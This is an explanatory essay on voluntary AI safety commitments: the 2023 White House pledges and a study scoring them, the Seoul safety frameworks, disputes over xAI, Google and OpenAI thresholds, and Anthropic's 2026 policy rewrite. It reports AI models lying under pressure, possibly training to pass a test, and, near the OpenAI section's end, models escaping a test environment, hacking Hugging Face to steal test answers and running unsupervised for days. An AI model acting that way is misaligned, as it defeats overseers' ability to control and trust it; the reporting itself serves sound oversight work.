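Imagine a company in which a family owns 50% of the shares. Local funds own 10% and always vote with the family. Small shareholders own the other 40% and never vote, so nobody votes against management. The country then publishes a stewardship code, and a US fund manager buys 5% of the company from the small shareholders. At the next meeting, the manager votes against a director. Opposition rises from zero to almost 8% of the votes cast, and the purchase may have raised the share price slightly. The local funds have signed the code and published their policies, but they still vote as they did before.

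A stewardship code can have measurable effects without changing how its own signatories behave. In that case, anyone who looked only at vote totals and share prices would conclude that stewardship had improved. The other shareholders may still be better off, since an American investor's vote against a bad director counts as much as a local investor's. An AI company's safety commitments could similarly attract customers and investors while its testing stayed the same.

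This may not explain both studies. Shiraishi and colleagues found the rise in value at companies where institutions in general owned a large share, while Nguyen and Wang found the rise in opposition at companies where US institutions owned a small share, and these may be mostly different companies. The countries differ too. Six of Shiraishi and colleagues' thirteen countries had a principle on stepping up pressure, and four of those six (Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Italy) had adopted their codes by 2013, before Nguyen and Wang's period begins. Perhaps the earlier codes made investors more demanding and the later ones worked mainly as signals.

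The national evidence doesn't fit that explanation very well, even though it would reconcile the two studies. Signs that investors changed their votes are clearer in Japan, whose code was one of the later ones, than in Britain's first years. An average across nine jurisdictions could easily hide a change like that in one of them.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare individual funds' votes before and after they signed. If every fund votes as it did before and only the mix of owners changes, the code has worked by attracting different owners. The comparison would require a list of signatories and a record of each fund's votes, and Singapore has no official list of signatories.

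## The 2023 White House commitments on AI

In July 2023, President Biden announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and other flaws in new models (known as red-teaming);
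2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to show that audio or images are AI-generated;
6. publish reports on each major new model, including its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
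8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, shortly before it released its own AI features, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024).

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Some of them were. For example, it is clear whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI. But it is hard to say when a company has failed to "work toward" sharing information or to prioritise research.

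The scope was also unclear. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". Suppose one company releases the world's best model in March and a rival releases a slightly weaker one in April. If the frontier moves with each release, the rival has promised nothing about its April model. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which would probably include the April one. But it also added qualifiers, such as that companies had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

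### No deadlines and no one to check

The companies agreed to start immediately, but the text set no deadlines for finishing. The sixth commitment required companies to report on their models, but no commitment required them to report on how they were keeping their promises. The White House did not assign anyone to check. In the announcement, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" while it worked on an executive order and legislation. Claims Journal (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

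The White House meant the commitments to be temporary. It described them as only a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A government that expects to pass a law soon has less reason to set up an inspectorate to check whether companies keep voluntary commitments.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House had not assigned anyone to check whether companies kept these commitments. Two years later, university researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and gave each company one point or none per indicator. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security controls for the weights, a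 programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

The researchers then wrote criteria for each indicator. For example, to get the point for empowering its "trust and safety" team, which deals with misuse and harmful content, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. The researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored press reports and leaks.

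Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. Even with the promises broken into small parts, it was often unclear whether a company had kept one. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company loses as many points for lacking a tool to detect its own AI-generated images as for not restricting access to its model weights.

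### Who scored well, and on what

Companies scored 52% on average, according to the conference abstract of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Other versions give 53% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
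| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

Half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and they received full marks for the watermarking commitment by default. The other eight still averaged about 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Six of them helped run the industry body that develops a shared standard for labelling content.

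The figure for model weights depends on how Palantir is scored, since as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. In the study's detailed score table, Palantir gets a default pass on this commitment too, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Palantir's overall score there is 47%, with half of its points coming from commitments that did not apply to it.

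Early signatories did much better than later ones. The seven companies from July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight from September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the researchers stopped collecting documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. (Apple had only five months, which may partly explain its score.)

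Signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer of frontier models. Inflection signed in July with the first group but scored only 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and had the six highest scores. Membership itself earned them up to two points for sharing information, but this explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

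### Disclosure and practice

The study's main limit is that it scores only what companies disclose, and they may do more than they disclose. Salesforce sells services that detect insider threats, but got no point for having an insider-threat programme because it had not clearly said that it used one for its own AI. It also got no point for its 19 internal red-teaming exercises because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. It is hard to believe that all 11 companies that scored zero for weight security left their weights unprotected.

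A company may also do less than it discloses. The researchers relied on companies' own documents, so they could not tell whether a description of a security programme was accurate. The FRC had the same problem when it graded UK stewardship statements, and it had also given signatories feedback on how to improve. AI companies had not seen the researchers' rubric when they wrote their documents, so they are less likely to have written them to score well. That advantage would disappear if someone repeated the exercise every year.

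The limit matters least for the sixth commitment, because there the companies promised to publish. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A company could reply that its model was outside the scope or that publishing the results would have been irresponsible, which the text allows for, but it can't reply that it did the work privately.

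Wang and colleagues accept that their scores may miss work that companies keep private. But they argue that companies that make public promises should disclose, without being asked, how they are keeping them, in a form outsiders can verify. Most could disclose more without harming their security or business. The researchers suggest a report six months after signing, listing what the company has done about each promise. They also want future commitments to define success and to fit what each company does, since a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that does not build models.

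Several companies had published accounts of their progress, which the researchers did not always accept. Meta, for example, counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. The researchers' reading seems right, because public reporting was already a separate promise. A standard report would make such disagreements visible, but somebody would still have to read it and object.

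### Cost, secrecy or vagueness

Secrecy probably explains some of the low scores on model weight security, since a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two of the three practices, so they apparently didn't think this was too dangerous. Secrecy also can't explain why half the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

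Vagueness may have raised some scores. The seventh commitment includes "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" but does not define how much is enough, and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment on model weights was much more specific, and companies did worst on it.

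Cost fits the pattern better if we also count what a company gains. Every company described its models' abilities, which is advertising, and joined a government-run AI safety consortium, which was presumably cheap. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, which takes specialists and time. UK asset managers similarly favoured the kinds of engagement they could do cheaply at many companies. But Apple could have afforded any of these practices, and the study has no data on what each one cost.

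The study scored only 16 companies, once each, so we can't confidently separate these explanations. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much of the good practice was due to the commitments or rule out that OpenAI would have scored 83% without signing them.

### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments were not part of that order. Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone", and nobody seems to have formally ended them. The official text is now on an archived website that the government no longer updates. The same site holds the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

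The administration that had promised to remind the companies had left office, so mostly outsiders had to notice what the companies did. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

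The researchers had praised Anthropic's page tracking its voluntary commitments as a model for other companies, and the page is still up. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic labels each practice with related pledges, such as those made at the Seoul summit, but no label refers to the 2023 White House commitments. The practices include red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws and public reports on new models, so the company seems to be doing much of what it promised in 2023, but a reader would have trouble using the page to check those promises one by one.

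In September 2026 the White House obtained new promises, which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes as voluntary safety standards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only five of the 16 companies that signed the earlier commitments are on this list, and Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are among those missing.

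The new document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four points and focuses on internal controls and independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees it as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

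The companies' new agreement does at least address two of the gaps in the 2023 text. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This time, outsiders will be able to tell within weeks whether the companies have missed a deadline.

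## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline, so nobody could say when a company was late. The next joint pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, did have a deadline. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

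This group was more international. Besides Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, it included xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading AI developers had agreed to give testers access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

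### A promise to stop

Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples, and it was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. AGORA's copy of the text makes no exception for a company whose competitors develop or deploy such models anyway.

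The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, unless disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics helped assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company can keep that last promise by stating that no outsider is involved. This is close to "comply or explain", and it also depends on readers who can act on what the company discloses.

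Under the commitments, it should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons. The commitments cover only "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report, though it did promise to publish a framework.

### Who published one

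Three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met the deadline easily. All three had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report for the Paris summit, cites a framework from December 2023, five months before the company promised in Seoul to write one.

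Several other companies published at the last minute. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. So at least eight of the sixteen companies had published something in time, although xAI's was a draft that was mostly placeholders.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that had caught Anthropic deleting its White House commitments, also graded the sixteen Seoul signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

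Four more companies have signed since May 2024, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks: ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Nvidia and Magic, a small coding-AI developer. Of the other eight signatories, IBM summarised its existing practices, Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing (Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and Minimax). Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

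The companies that missed the deadline seem to have faced few consequences. The UK government's last recorded change to its page on the commitments was to add the new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. It has recorded no removals. Japan's FSA runs its list of stewardship signatories in much the same way, whereas Britain's FRC would by now have had several chances to remove the companies that missed the deadline.

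### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what the twelve companies published. Its researchers, at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, turned practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation into 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risks, and who makes the decisions.

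Each company scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment 25%, and thorough coverage with minor gaps 75%. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety frameworks and much else. Seven outside experts read the evidence up to June 2026 and gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The table puts their grades for safety frameworks next to the SaferAI scores.

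| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not covered |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | not covered |
| Magic | 11% | not covered |
| Naver | 10% | not covered |
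| Cohere | 8% | not covered |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

The two rankings nearly agree on the five companies they share. This is weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would provide, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading.

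The percentages are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and nobody has decades of experience in running frontier AI safely. It is fairer to compare each company with what the others have already put in writing. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The gap is widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could copy much of their governance from banks or airlines. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. The companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten scored at least 50%.

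Some of the best commitments may have been easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the leading five, and the researchers suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their promises. G42 scored 90% for committing to yearly outside audits. G42 may well hold them, but an audit that could delay a model is much harder to accept for a company racing to release the world's best one. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score.

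The results also show that the frameworks fall short of the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks use words like "severe" without defining them. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% on outside audits and reviews because they mentioned outside expertise but did not commit to an audit.

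### Revised frameworks

British asset managers improved their stewardship statements quickly once the FRC began to grade them. The AI frameworks have become more detailed in some ways, but several of their promises have weakened.

Google and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both scores fell. One of Google's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the later one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI said in February 2025 that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it said only that it "may" do so.

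These changes don't prove that either company became less careful, and Google's framework now also covers manipulation and the company's internal use of its models. But the researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording. In Seoul, both companies had promised to publish their reasons for changes. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, it did explain its reasons at length.

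The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative.

These conditions are a problem because companies can trigger them for each other. Suppose companies A and B each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. B misses a launch date and ships without its safeguards, intending to add them a month later. A then drops its own. When B's safeguards are ready, B can cite A's decision and leave them off. Neither company now has any safeguards, although only B broke its promise, and only for a month.

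There is a case for such conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Safety could also suffer if the less careful competitor ends up with the best model. But the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high has no such condition, and it is hard to see how a company can keep both that promise and a conditional version of it.

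Wildeford argues that frameworks can matter even if nobody enforces them, because courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A safety practice that becomes common can therefore turn into a legal standard. This could help if most companies keep strong safeguards, but the standard of reasonable care may fall if they all weaken their safeguards together.

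The institute's overall grades, which cover all six of its areas, have tended to fall. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which graded eight companies. By July 2026, four of them had lower grades, three were unchanged and only Meta had improved. OpenAI's fall was marginal. The new edition added indicators for military work and serious incidents, so some of the decline may reflect changes in what the experts assessed.

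### What a score for a text misses

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. Stelling and colleagues mention this, but they also give xAI 75% for its commitment to publish information about risks, one of the highest scores on that criterion. They were scoring the written commitment, which was fairly good, rather than whether xAI kept it.

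As with the White House scores, a company can lose marks for saying little about work it does well, so readers can't tell from a low score whether a company is careless or secretive.

The scores also don't measure whether a process is good. A company could define a threshold precisely but set it so high that no model would reach it before doing harm. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and advises the leadership. But the leadership can make decisions without the committee, and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove that power.

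Outsiders can learn more when a model comes close to a limit its developer has set. Three such cases have led to public disputes, and *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes all of them. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, so this is a critic's account, but it includes the companies' replies.

### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI's August 2025 framework contained an unusually exact rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

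xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since people don't go to a coding tool for honest conversation. But programmers do need to know whether it really ran the tests it says it ran. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. And if xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

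The dispute is only about which models the rule covers. xAI wrote the rule, and in August 2025 nobody else had clear authority to interpret it. California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, so the state's attorney general could now take up a similar case.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained the model until it passed this particular test. An outside tester could find out which by using similar questions that xAI had not seen.

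This dispute was possible because xAI had committed to an exact number. If it had promised to avoid "unacceptable levels of dishonesty", a rate of 71.9% would not have clearly broken its commitment. Companies that watched this happen have a reason to prefer vague thresholds, much as some British boards preferred vague explanations.

Even an exact threshold does little to constrain a company unless crossing it has consequences. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach to the decision to release a model, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

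### Google and the duty to test again

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google re-evaluates a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the extra thinking time, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a better comparison. Even so, the update very likely brought a material increase in performance.

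The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that "additional safety evaluations" had shown the launch to be safe. A week after the Deep Think update, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

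That is an inference from the timing, and Google may have kept its rule anyway. Gallagher quotes a duty to evaluate, which Google says it met. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 25% for public disclosure because its framework lists the capabilities it tracks but doesn't commit Google to publishing the evaluation results. So Google could have tested the new model thoroughly, told nobody, and still complied with its framework. That secrecy would have been harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise to be open about how Google carries out the framework.

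Google could settle most of this by saying which model Deep Think ran on and when it did the testing. Otherwise, only someone with a right to see the company's records could do so. A pension fund that doubted an asset manager's account of its voting could ask to see the votes and move its money if it didn't get them. Probably few Gemini users have asked Google for the test dates.

### OpenAI and the meaning of "High"

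The OpenAI dispute is harder, because the two sides disagree about what the rule says as well as whether the company followed it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test: professional hacking competitions, attacks on real web applications, and complete operations on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI did not think this proved the model was High, but treated it as High because the company could not rule that out.

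That designation is supposed to trigger several kinds of safeguard. Some keep hackers from stealing or misusing the model. Others protect against the model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do while they use it heavily inside the company. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put this last kind in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

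OpenAI said that the critics had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the framework requires these extra safeguards for a High model only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in OpenAI's tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

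Outside evidence supports OpenAI on this point. Irregular, a security firm, tested the model, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given. The model kept losing track of what it was doing between stages and did not adapt when its early assumptions turned out to be wrong. But these were hacking scenarios, and a model might do better on long programming jobs. OpenAI itself says in its system card that the model can take on "long-running tasks" and make coherent progress "across long horizons". The Midas Project also pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

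OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. But it left out the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy in tests, even though the company did not consider those tests definitive. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have applied both sets of safeguards.

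The rule OpenAI describes is reasonable, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. The problem is the timing, because OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model in question. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the plan's text ambiguous, and objected that OpenAI had neither followed the plan nor updated it before the release.

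Under "comply or explain", OpenAI could have said that it was departing from the rule for this model and explained why. That is legally risky in California, where the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so admitting a departure might mean admitting a violation. A company therefore has good reason to say that it complied and that the framework's text was unclear. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

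The argument about autonomy became much harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, asked where the missing safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

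Johnston, Calvin and others also thought that the models might have reached the higher threshold, Critical, at which OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach Critical is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. But Johnston noted that the other way involves finding flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough.

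OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. That committee is part of OpenAI's board, which can reverse the leadership's decisions under the framework, so OpenAI's own directors could settle the question.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and soon afterwards it announced that it would rewrite the framework. A new version could specify when the misalignment safeguards apply and how severe a flaw has to be. It could also move the thresholds so that neither question comes up again, in which case the Seoul commitments would require OpenAI to publish its reasons.

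## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, about six months before OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its own framework. For more than two years, the policy had included an unusually clear promise to stop work if safety fell behind. The company replaced that promise with a system of goals and reports, and published its reasons for the change.

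### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version loosely on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter containment for deadlier organisms. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels. A program that only played chess was at level 1, and the chatbots of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made a catastrophe such as a biological attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

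Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

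Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the first warning and the danger point. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. Anthropic also tested whenever effective compute had quadrupled, so a model that passed at 90 units would face its next test at 360, well short of 600.

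Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and even then it would consult governments before loosening the rules. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

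### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still contained the promise. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding requirements into its recommendations for the industry, and it says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

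| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | A list of measures for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements for reaching the next level | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
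| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

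Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has hardly any. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic has therefore dropped its promise to stop in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably more dangerous than a race where it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful.

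The risk reports are a real addition. Each must cover every model the public can use and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the report must have approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose the board. But the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions.

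The roadmap has produced some results. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which was easy because it only had to start them. A later, harder goal was to have an internal method at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as done on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and judged the result itself.

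Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes added oversight by letting the trust demand an outside review and requiring it to approve the reviewers. Another reduced oversight slightly. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance were to see the unredacted risk reports. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises access to at least 200 employees, because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

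The company has also twice rewritten its definition of "highly capable", which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This sounds quite close to the second test, but Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has met the definition.

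### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons on the day of the change. The company had expected tests to show dangerous abilities clearly, but the tests had not shown them clearly. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

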